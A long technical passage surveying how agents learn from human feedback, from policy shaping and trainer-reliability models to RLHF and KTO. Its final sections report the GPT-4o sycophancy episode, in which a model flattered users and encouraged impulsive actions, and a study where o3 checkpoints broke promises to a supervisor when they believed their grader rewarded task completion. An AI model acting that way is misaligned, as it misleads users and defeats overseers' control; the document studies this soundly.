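People supervising real robots do not always correct them when they should. In the robot-arm experiment by Wang and colleagues, people missed more of the necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). The researchers consider these missed corrections worse for learning than unnecessary ones, because an agent that takes silence as approval will learn the failure as correct behaviour.

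The absence of a correction may also be weak evidence about any single action. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes eight people who supervised a learning robot in three simulated tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. If trainers wait for a stall, their silence suggests that the robot is making progress, but some of its actions may still be poor.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) adds that a policy can avoid interventions without being the right one. A trainer might let a robot take any of several routes, even if some are much better than others. The paper therefore uses interventions to narrow down the possible policies, but does not assume that all policies that avoid them are equally good.

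Trainers may also stay silent on purpose. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), which classifies the ways people teach robots, includes an "Observer" role in which the trainer holds back to encourage independence or to test what the robot has learned. This silence reflects the trainer's opinion of the robot's progress, and the trainer may have chosen it before the robot acted.

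## What a wrong model of the trainer costs

SABL usually failed to learn the right policy when its designer gave it the opposite of the trainer's real strategy. Advise ignores silence, so it cannot fail in this way, but it still assumes that the designer knows how often the trainer's labels are right, that the trainer's errors are independent, and that the agent knows which signal means "right". The version that Griffith and colleagues tested also assumes that each state has exactly one correct action. Basic SABL makes all of these assumptions too.

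### A wrong estimate of reliability

Griffith and colleagues tested what happens when the designer gives Advise the wrong value of C. Their simulated trainer labelled half of the agent's actions and was right 80 percent of the time. They ran Advise in Pac-Man and Frogger with C set to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.55.

When the agent assumed that each label had a 0.55 probability of being correct, it learned about as slowly in both games as it would have without a trainer. Under that assumption, each label multiplies the odds by 1.22 instead of 4, so the agent needs about seven labels to learn what it should have learned from one. An underestimate wastes the trainer's effort but does little other harm, because the agent still learns from environmental reward.

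With an estimate of 1.0, the agent learned faster than with the true value. Griffith and colleagues do not expect this to hold in general. They warn that an overestimate can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent, and recommend an estimate slightly above the true value but as close to it as possible.

Setting C = 1 is dangerous because it makes the factor C / (1 − C) infinite. Suppose "left" is correct, but the trainer's first label at the junction mistakenly praises "right". That label gives "right" a probability of 1 and the other directions 0. The dog's own experience cannot change this, because Advise multiplies the two policies and the zeros remain zero. The dog goes right at every visit until later labels cancel the first one. If 80 percent of the trainer's labels are correct and the trainer labels half of the dog's actions, this takes about three visits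 on average. If the trainer labels one action in a hundred, it takes about 170. Frequent labels may be why the overestimate did no harm in the test.

Griffith and colleagues left the problem of estimating C during learning to later work. One clue is how often trainers agree with themselves. If their errors are independent, two labels on the same action in the same state agree with probability

C² + (1 − C)²

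If a trainer's feedback is right with probability C and the errors are independent, two pieces of feedback on the same action in the same state agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². This is 0.68 for a trainer with C = 0.8 and 0.5 for one who presses buttons at random, so an agent could estimate C from how often the feedback agrees, without knowing any of the correct actions. But the probability is also 0.68 for a trainer with C = 0.2, so the agent must assume that the trainer is right more often than wrong.

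*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) presents a newer method for learning from unreliable feedback. The method learned from feedback with up to 40 percent noise in three test domains and significantly outperformed the methods it was compared with. If 40 percent of labels are wrong, each label should change the odds in Advise by a factor of only 1.5.

### Errors that repeat

Cederborg and colleagues call independent errors an approximation because a trainer who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

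Suppose the trainer wrongly praises "right" five times. With C = 0.8, the five labels give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that "right" is correct. If the trainer made one mistake and then repeated it, the five labels provide no more evidence than one, so the odds should be only 4 to 1.

This error can outweigh a lot of good evidence. Suppose the dog's own experience favours "left" over "right" by 99 to 1. After the five labels, Advise favours "right" by about 10 to 1. If it had counted the five as one, it would still favour "left" by about 25 to 1.

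Even a small chance of repetition makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the trainer forms one judgement of the action and repeats it, and a 90 percent chance that each judgement is independent. The likelihood ratio for five identical labels is then

(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 18

The ratio peaks at about 21 after four labels and then falls back towards 4, because a long run of identical labels suggests the trainer is repeating a single judgement.

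Estimating C from how often trainers agree with themselves also fails when they repeat their errors. A trainer who always makes the same mistakes agrees with themselves every time, and so appears perfectly reliable.

Such errors often have a cause that lies in the situation. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, give the example of a person who does not know how far a robot's joints can bend. This person's feedback may be good in general but wrong whenever the arm is near its limits. More labels from the same person would not help, so the researchers check the labels against environmental reward. Their method, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), has three steps:

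1. At the end of each episode, the agent adds up its reward. For every combination of state, action and label, it stores the highest total from any episode that included that combination.
2. It rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Its trust in a positive label is the rescaled total, and its trust in a negative label is 1 minus the rescaled total.
3. It keeps a label if its trust is above an upper threshold, reverses the label if its trust is below a lower one, and otherwise discards it.

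Suppose the stored totals range from −20 to 80, and the trainer criticises "left". If the dog earned 78 in the best episode where this happened, the rescaled total is 0.98 and the agent's trust in the criticism is 0.02. The thresholds for policy shaping are 0.05 and 0.35. Trust of 0.02 is below both, so the agent would treat the criticism as praise. If the best total had been 70, trust would be 0.1, which is between the thresholds, and the agent would ignore the criticism.

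In their simulation, an agent learned to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The researchers chose at random which states received correct feedback, so the errors depended on the state. They ran policy shaping with REPaIR at C = 0.8 and compared it with ordinary policy shaping at ten values of C, from 0.01 to 0.99. The table shows how many of these ten settings REPaIR beat, matched or lost to.

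| States with correct feedback | REPaIR significantly better | No significant difference | REPaIR significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR is therefore useful when the designer has no idea how reliable the trainer is. However, many of the settings it beat were poor guesses, and Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the best results came from a value of C that matched the quality of the feedback. When all the feedback was wrong, the four settings that beat REPaIR were probably values of C below 0.5, at which policy shaping already reverses the labels. The designer must choose the two thresholds for each task and learning algorithm, but they do not depend on the trainer.

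The researchers also tried REPaIR on a robot arm that learned to grasp a cup. A camera system gave the feedback, but the arm completely blocked its view of the cup in a quarter of the states. The area under the learning curve was 1,788 with REPaIR and 1,680 with ordinary policy shaping at C = 0.8. With only five runs of each method, the difference was not significant.

REPaIR requires a correct environmental reward, so it cannot help an agent that learns only from its trainer.

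*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) studies a similar problem with advice, where a person tells the agent what to do next. The agent gives each piece of advice three scores and trusts it only as much as the lowest one. The first score measures whether the person has given the same advice in that state before. The second uses the highest total reward the agent has earned after receiving the advice, much as REPaIR does. The third uses signs that the person is unsure, such as a slow response or certain facial movements.

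In a test on a small grid, a simulated adviser gave the agent bad advice in one state. When the bad advice varied, the first two scores helped the agent learn significantly faster than a method that reduced its trust at the same rate in every state. When the adviser repeated the same bad advice, these two scores gave no clear advantage. The first score doesn't help here because repeated bad advice is perfectly consistent.

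Adding the third score made learning significantly faster in this case too. But the researchers simulated the signs of uncertainty and made them misleading only 5 percent of the time, whereas a person who is confidently wrong would show no such signs.

### States with several correct actions

Suppose "left" and "right" lead to the house by equally short routes, and the trainer has praised each of them twice and criticised "ahead" once. With C = 0.8, the one-correct-action formula gives "left" and "right" each a probability of about 0.5 of being correct, because it allows only one of them to be correct. Applying the formula for each action separately gives both 0.94.

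The dog can still choose either direction safely, but other parts of the system may work less well. An agent that asks for labels where it is most uncertain would keep asking about this junction, and one that estimates the trainer's reliability would conclude that half of the praise was mistaken.

If the trainer praises only "left", the praise also counts against "right", so the dog may never learn the second route, which it would need if something blocked the first.

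Griffith and colleagues took points from all but one of the good actions, which works in an experiment but changes the task. Cederborg and colleagues instead considered each action separately, which keeps the task the same but requires the trainer to label more actions.

A trainer who knows about several good routes must also decide which of them to teach. Sahni and colleagues compared simulated trainers with different approaches:

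- The "all policy" trainer approved of every correct action.
- "Single policy" trainers approved of one correct action in each state and criticised the rest, even those that were equally good.
- "Single path" trainers gave feedback only along one route to the goal.
- The adaptive trainer favoured the correct actions that the agent had already tried most often. If the agent had gone left five times and right three times, and both were correct, the trainer would praise "right" with probability e⁻², or 0.14.

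In one task, the agent could reach the goal by two equally short routes, but one was lined with pits. Falling into a pit lost the agent 10 points and ended the attempt. The agent learned fastest from trainers that taught only the safe route. Even a trainer that taught the risky route and criticised the start of the safe one did better than one that approved of both routes. With the risky-route trainer, the agent's average reward was significantly below the maximum until episode 109, compared with episode 177 for the trainer that approved of both. Sahni and colleagues explain that teaching a single route leaves the agent with less to explore.

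The ranking changed when the agent started each attempt from a random position on a larger grid. This grid had 57 states with two correct actions each, which gives 2⁵⁷ optimal policies. The all policy and adaptive trainers now did best, because the agent had to learn a correct action for every state.

Criticising a good action therefore does the most harm when the agent will need that action later. This may help explain why people taught Pac-Man better than a program whose feedback was based on only one way to win. The ghost sometimes turns at random, so Pac-Man can end up in many different positions and cannot always follow the same route.

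These trainers were all programs, but Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies*, also asked people what they would prefer to teach. In a task with a risky route, 60 percent preferred to discourage the agent from exploring it, and 40 percent had no preference. A trainer who discourages a risky route that is as short as the alternative deliberately criticises correct actions. Advise would treat these labels as errors, and they are likely to recur because the trainer has a reason for them.

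### Signals with unknown meanings

With two buttons, the designer can decide which one means "right". With speech, gestures or brain signals, the agent first has to learn which signals mean "right" and which mean "wrong". Designers usually collect examples of signals with known meanings in a calibration session, which can take 30 to 40 minutes for brain signals.

In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011), an agent learned the task and the trainer's way of giving feedback at the same time. It started with a few signals with known meanings and used them to learn the meanings of new ones.

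Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, removed the need for any known signals. Their agent has a list of possible tasks, and it tests each one as follows:

1. It assumes that the trainer is teaching this task, and marks each past signal "correct" or "incorrect" according to whether the action before it suited the task.
2. It trains a classifier on all the signals except one, then checks whether the classifier predicts the mark on that one. It repeats this for every signal.
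3. It prefers the task whose marks are easiest to predict.

When the assumed task is right, signals with the same label resemble each other, but a wrong task mixes approving and disapproving signals under each label, so the classifier does worse. Grizou (2019) explains in *An intriguing AI paradigm* that a trainer could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, as long as they did so consistently.

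The researchers tested the method on brain signals recorded earlier from people watching a device make right and wrong moves. A simulated agent had to find which of 25 cells on a grid was the goal. With the new method, it never identified a wrong cell as its first goal. With classifiers calibrated on 200 to 400 examples, the first goal was right in 23 to 76 percent of runs, depending on signal quality and the number of examples. The new method needed more steps when signals were poor, and it could not settle on a goal within 500 steps when given artificial signals that a classifier labelled correctly less than 60 percent of the time.

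Once the agent has found the first goal, it can use that goal to label all the earlier signals, so it learns later goals faster.

Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, then tested this approach live with eight people. Each person could control a cursor without prior calibration by watching it and mentally judging its moves. The results were similar to those of ordinary calibration, though this comparison relied on simulations and earlier experiments.

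### When the goal and the meaning cannot be separated

Grizou and colleagues use a T-shaped path to illustrate the main difficulty. Suppose a dog has to reach either the left or the right end of the T's bar. Its trainer uses a chime and a buzz, but the dog does not know which means "correct".

| Move | Trainer's signal | Meaning if the goal is on the left | Meaning if the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
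| Left along the bar | Chime | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right along the bar | Buzz | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the stem | Chime | Correct | Correct |

If the dog only moves along the bar, it cannot learn which end is the goal, however many signals it hears. Either the chime means "correct" and the goal is on the left, or the chime means "incorrect" and the goal is on the right. Moving up the stem is correct whichever end is the goal, so the chime after that move must mean "correct", and the goal must be on the left.

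The dog needs to move up and down the stem to learn what the signals mean, and along the bar to learn the goal. In simulations by Grizou and colleagues, an agent that planned its moves to resolve both questions found the first goal faster than one that considered only its uncertainty about the goal.

Some tasks have no moves like those on the stem. Iturrate and colleagues warn that symmetrical goals, such as opposite corners of a grid, can be hard to tell apart. They gave the cursor an extra action to indicate that it had reached the goal, which was correct in only one cell. They also relied on brain signals being stronger on average after an error than after a correct move. This second solution requires the designer to know something about the signals in advance.

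The same ambiguity arises in Advise if a trainer's labels may be reversed. Suppose a junction has only two directions. One trainer wants the dog to go left and has a consistency of 0.8. Another wants it to go right but has confused the buttons, so has a consistency of 0.2. Both trainers praise "left" 80 percent of the time and "right" 20 percent of the time, so the learner can't distinguish them from their labels, however many it receives.

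A third direction can resolve this ambiguity if only one direction is correct. A reliable trainer then usually praises one direction and criticises the other two, while a trainer with reversed labels usually criticises one and praises two. If any number of directions can be correct, the ambiguity returns, because a reliable trainer who approves only of "left" gives the same labels as a reversed one who approves of "ahead" and "right". Assuming that each state has one correct action can therefore help an agent understand its trainer, even though the assumption causes problems in tasks with several good routes.

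Environmental reward can also settle the question, as it does in REPaIR, if the trainer wants what the environment rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy is then

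π = p(R)

An observer sees only π. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce the same policy. In particular, the observer can reverse both parts. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who competently pursues a goal therefore behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it, much as the two trainers at the junction give the same labels. More observation does not help, because the result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

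Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, for example that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that the person wants to do exactly what they do.

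These mistakes could lead to large losses. Whatever policy an agent follows, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that the person's behaviour alone cannot rule out.

The argument about simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and the claim that the true explanation is much more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture. The result also applies only to an observer who prefers simple explanations but assumes nothing else about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rationally they pursue it. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake.

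In Advise, the assumption that C is above 0.5 plays this role. The designer needs to know much less to make this assumption than to specify an exact value of C, but at a junction with only two directions, no record of labels could show that the assumption was false.

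## Large problems and language models

Advise and the basic version of SABL keep a separate record of labels for each state. This works in Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent often returns to the same state, but a robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Nearly every state the robot encounters has no labels, so the formula that treats each action separately gives every action a probability of 0.5, however many labels the trainer has given in other states. A chatbot has the same problem, because two conversations rarely match word for word.

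In large tasks, a label can still be evidence about the right action, but the agent needs a way to apply it to similar states. Goal-directed SABL does this with a list of 192 candidate policies. Nobody could write out such a list for a chatbot, so larger systems use a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that can make predictions for inputs it has never received.

### Deep Policy Shaping

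*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaced Advise's table with a network that takes the state as input and outputs, for each action, a probability *q* that the action is correct. Any number of actions can be correct in a given state.

The network never receives the truth about an action, only the trainer's labels, so Wei and colleagues treat the truth as a hidden variable. If a label agrees with it with probability C, then

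P(positive label) = qC + (1 − q)(1 − C)

P(negative label) = q(1 − C) + (1 − q)C

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is −log of the probability the network gave to the observed label. With C = 1, this is the standard loss for a yes-or-no question, and training pushes the network to match every label.

A lower C limits the effect of a surprising label. Suppose the network gives "right" a probability of 0.01 and the trainer then praises it. The loss is 4.6 with C = 1 but only 1.6 with C = 0.8, because the praise can then be explained as a mistake by the trainer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's log-odds is also about 34 times smaller.

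Wei and colleagues' loss uses the same probabilities as the original policy shaping for a single label but combines several labels differently, although they describe the two as matching when states are discrete. In Advise, an action is either correct or not, and every label on it is evidence about that one fact. The network's loss treats the truth as if it could differ from one label to the next. The network therefore learns from the proportion of labels that are positive, whereas Advise uses the difference between the positive and negative counts. After ten positive and eight negative labels with C = 0.8, Advise gives the action a probability of 0.94, but the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.59. After two positive labels and no negative ones, Advise again gives 0.94, but the loss is lowest at *q* = 1.

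Networks can also give confident but wrong outputs for unfamiliar states, where a table would give 0.5. To reduce this problem, Wei and colleagues used an ensemble of several sets of outputs on top of shared layers, because ensembles tend to give better estimates of uncertainty.

Deep Policy Shaping multiplies the network's predictions by the policy of an ordinary reinforcement learner with Boltzmann exploration. As in the earlier versions that used Boltzmann exploration, the temperature determines how much reward a label is worth. Here it falls from 100 towards 0.05 during training, so the same prediction is worth up to 2,000 times less reward by the end. The method also gradually moves all predictions towards 0.5 in case the network has learned the trainer's mistakes, a decay that Advise did not need.

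Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. A program labelled an action every ten steps for the first 10,000 steps. The researchers compared the method with DQN-TAMER, which combines a neural-network version of TAMER with the same kind of reinforcement learner. The table shows the area under the learning curve in millions, first for the best of ten parameter settings and then averaged over 100 random settings.

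| Correct labels | Settings | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | No trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Best | 18.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| | Average | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 75% | Best | 15.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| | Average | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | Best | 14.4 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| | Average | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |

Deep Policy Shaping was significantly better than DQN-TAMER in only two of the six comparisons: the average setting with perfect labels and the best setting with 75 percent correct labels. The averages matter more in practice, because having a person train an agent a hundred times to find good settings is not feasible. With 60 percent correct labels, both methods did worse in the average setting than an agent with no trainer, significantly so for DQN-TAMER.

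These results show that an agent can treat feedback as a label on the right action even if it never returns to a state. But the program made its errors at random, and Deep Policy Shaping received the true value of C. A person's errors often depend on the situation, and a network could make them more harmful than a table would, because it applies a mistaken label to similar states as well as the one where the error occurred.

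### Deep COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to neural networks. Their agent played Minecraft, a game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks, and received only images of 84 × 84 pixels. Deep COACH still uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage, but makes three main changes:

1. Before training, the network learns to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from random play. Its image-processing layers then stay fixed, so feedback only has to adjust a few small layers.
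2. The agent stores each signal together with up to ten recent steps, and reuses these recordings in many later updates.
3. A strong bonus keeps the action probabilities close to even. Because the agent always takes the most probable action, a few signals can then change what it does.

The agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals. The original COACH sometimes gave one action such a high probability that feedback could no longer change it. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, sometimes forgot what it had learned and did not recover. But the only trainers were two of the paper's co-authors, and each task had only three to five runs.

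Reusing old signals also conflicts with the idea behind COACH. Arumugam and colleagues multiply each stored step by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. If that probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, the step counts double. This corrects for changes in the agent's policy, but not for changes in how the trainer judges the same action. If a trainer praised a dog for taking a detour when it was a beginner, that praise stays in the memory even after the dog has learned the shortest route and the trainer would criticise the detour.

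Arumugam and colleagues cite the decline in feedback during training as a sign that feedback depends on the policy. In the gold-block task, however, most signals were negative, so the trainers may simply have had fewer mistakes to criticise.

### Inferring a reward

Deep Policy Shaping and Deep COACH both use feedback to learn what the agent should do. Jeon and colleagues instead use it to infer what the trainer values. In their framework, reward-rational choice, every signal is a choice from a set of options, and each option stands for some robot behaviour. If *c* is an option and ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for, then

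P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options *c′*, and β measures how reliably people choose the option with the highest reward. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward function *r*. Their formula for praise and punishment is a special case.

The same formula covers demonstrations, comparisons and spoken instructions, so a robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods if they are independent given the reward. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were more useful later.

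The framework can also interpret inaction. A person watching a robot can switch it off, which stands for the robot stopping where it is, or do nothing, which stands for it carrying on. Suppose stopping is worth 0, carrying on is worth either +5 or −5, and β is 0.5. The person does nothing with probability 0.92 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so inaction favours the first case by about 12 to 1. For praise and punishment, however, Jeon and colleagues list only the two buttons as options. To include silence, a designer would have to decide what behaviour it stands for, which depends on the trainer's strategy.

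A reward can be more useful than a policy when the environment changes. Suppose praise has taught a dog to take the left-hand path at a junction to reach a bone. If someone moves the bone to the right-hand path, a dog following the learned policy still goes left. A dog that has inferred that the trainer wants it to reach the bone can plan a new route. Some agents in Knox and Stone's maze planned new routes in this way when the researchers blocked their usual path.

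This works only if the trainer's goal stays the same and the agent can predict the effects of its actions in the new environment. The inferred reward must also describe the goal itself. Before the bone moved, a reward of 1 for turning left would have explained the praise just as well as a reward for reaching the bone, but it would not have transferred. Feedback from a single environment may not be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

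Goal-directed SABL comes close to inferring a reward, because each of its 192 policies is the best way to pursue a particular goal. Once the agent has identified the goal, a program could compute a new policy for a different map. Advise does not infer a goal, so it has no goal information to transfer to a new map.

### Preferences as judgements of advantage

For a language model, the conversation so far is the state and the model's next response is the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward without moving too far from its original policy.

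The usual reward model assumes that people prefer whichever behaviour earns more reward. For two short segments of behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂, this gives

P(σ₁ preferred) = S(Σ r over σ₁ − Σ r over σ₂)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), as in A-SABL. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead compare how close each segment is to the best possible behaviour:

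P(σ₁ preferred) = S(Σ A\* over σ₁ − Σ A\* over σ₂)

Here A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the advantage of an action when the agent follows the best policy afterwards. It is 0 for a correct action and negative for any other. At the junction, it is 0 for "left", −3 for "right" and −6 for "ahead". The regret of a segment is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed.

Suppose a dog loses one point for each step it takes before reaching its house. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the house, and another shows two steps away. Both segments earn −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first with probability 0.98.

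The regret model resembles policy shaping, because the trainer judges whether an action is right after considering its consequences. It also distinguishes small mistakes from large ones. Unlike the advantage in COACH, the optimal advantage A\* does not depend on the learner's current behaviour.

In a delivery game on a grid, the regret model predicted online workers' preferences better than the usual model and led to policies that better matched their interests. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in tasks they do not understand well.

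Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences of this kind identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The usual model cannot guarantee this. For example, if every reward in the dog's task rises by two points, each step earns +1 and the dog should avoid the house for as long as possible. But the usual model still predicts the same preferences between segments of equal length. The regret model's guarantee covers only the environment where people gave the preferences, so the learned reward may not transfer to another.

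### What RLHF may be learning

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that fitting the usual reward model to people whose preferences actually follow regret produces an estimate of the optimal advantage function, A\*. Maximising the total of the exact A\* still gives an optimal policy, because the best action in every state scores 0 and no action scores higher.

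Errors in the estimate can create positive reward cycles. If four steps around a loop each score +0.1 by mistake, the agent gains 0.4 on every lap and may never finish the task. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grids, comparing agents that added up the estimates with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 tests. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ended the task.

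Knox and colleagues argue that interpreting the learned scores as advantages better explains how developers train chatbots. People usually compare single responses, and training then treats each response as a separate choice, with a discount factor of 0, although a conversation has many turns. This ignores a response's effect on later turns if the scores are rewards, but advantages already include that effect. If the scores are advantages, RLHF is closer to TAMER, and to treating feedback as a judgement of the right action, than its name suggests.

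The two interpretations lead to the same training program, so a chatbot's success is not evidence for one over the other. Which one is correct depends on whether people consider the rest of the conversation when they compare two responses. Neither model covers silence, because both assume that people always prefer one of the two responses.

### Learning from single ratings

Chatbot users rarely compare two responses, but they can rate one with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual responses labelled "good" or "bad". The method is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

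For a prompt *x* and response *y*, KTO starts from the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the original one. The loss for each label is

good response: λ_D × [1 − S(β(r(x, y) − z₀))]

bad response: λ_U × [1 − S(β(z₀ − r(x, y)))]

The reference point z₀ is the average of *r* over the model's own responses, which measures how far its policy has moved from the original. Reducing the loss raises *r* for good responses and lowers it for bad ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer correct for an imbalance in the labels. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one.

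Rearranging the definition of *r* shows the similarity to policy shaping:

log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)

Like KTO, Advise adds a contribution from the labels to the logarithm of an existing policy, but each label adds or subtracts a fixed amount determined by C. KTO has no estimate of C, and a label's effect depends on how far *r* is from z₀. With β = 0.1, a "good" label on a response 60 below z₀ has about a hundredth of the effect it would have at z₀.

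KTO therefore gives almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, as Deep Policy Shaping does when C is below 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects the model from mistaken labels, but acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. The reference point changes with the model's behaviour, which resembles COACH, but a "good" label never counts as criticism.

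In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of responses. In one comparison on school mathematics problems, DPO scored 40.0 percent and KTO scored 53.5 percent, or 50.0 percent when it received only one response from each pair. In another test, KTO beat DPO even after the researchers removed 90 percent of the good examples.

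The researchers made most of these labels from existing comparisons, calling the preferred response "good" and the other "bad", rather than asking people to rate single responses. The tests therefore show that KTO can learn from binary labels, but not how well it learns from the ratings that users choose to give. More recently, *MR-Align* (2025) used KTO's kind of binary labels to make reasoning models more factual.

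### Ratings that users do not give

KTO learns only from labelled responses, so it has no equivalent of SABL's model of silence. This could waste a lot of information. Suppose users never make mistakes and press thumbs-up after 2 percent of good responses and thumbs-down after 6 percent of bad ones. One silence multiplies the odds that a response is good by 0.98 / 0.94, or 1.04, which is almost no evidence. But 100 independent silences after equivalent responses multiply the odds by about 65. If the two percentages were swapped, the same silences would be equally strong evidence that the responses were bad. To learn from silence, a developer would therefore need to know the users' strategy or infer it as I-SABL does.

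Silence also affects which labels the developer receives. If users rate 4 percent of good answers that agree with them but only 1 percent of good answers that correct them, the agreeable answers get four times as many thumbs-up. KTO's weights cannot correct for this, because λ_D applies equally to all good labels.

### The sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

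According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the model's memory of users and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept it in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem.

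OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, instead describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company trains its models, and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company may have used ratings in some other way before the update. Neither statement isolates the effect of the ratings, so the episode is evidence that they contributed to sycophancy, but not that they were the sole or main cause.

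Treating the ratings as labels would not necessarily have prevented this. If many users approve of the same flattering answer, their errors are not independent, and each thumbs-up would raise the probability that Advise assigns to the wrong judgement. Advise can recover if the environmental reward contradicts the trainer, and OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have provided a similar check until the new signals weakened it.

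A model of the users might have helped more. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up may be weaker evidence about quality, because a user can like an answer that is wrong. Sahni and colleagues' version of policy shaping could weight the two differently, because it has separate probabilities for praise and criticism.

Users who tried the update in tests before its release also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

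### Models that learn to please their grader

A language model can also learn to aim for the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

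A model that follows its developers' intentions and one that tries to please its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

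Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In tests of coding style, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. This suggests that training made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular, and that the late version had not simply absorbed the documents better.

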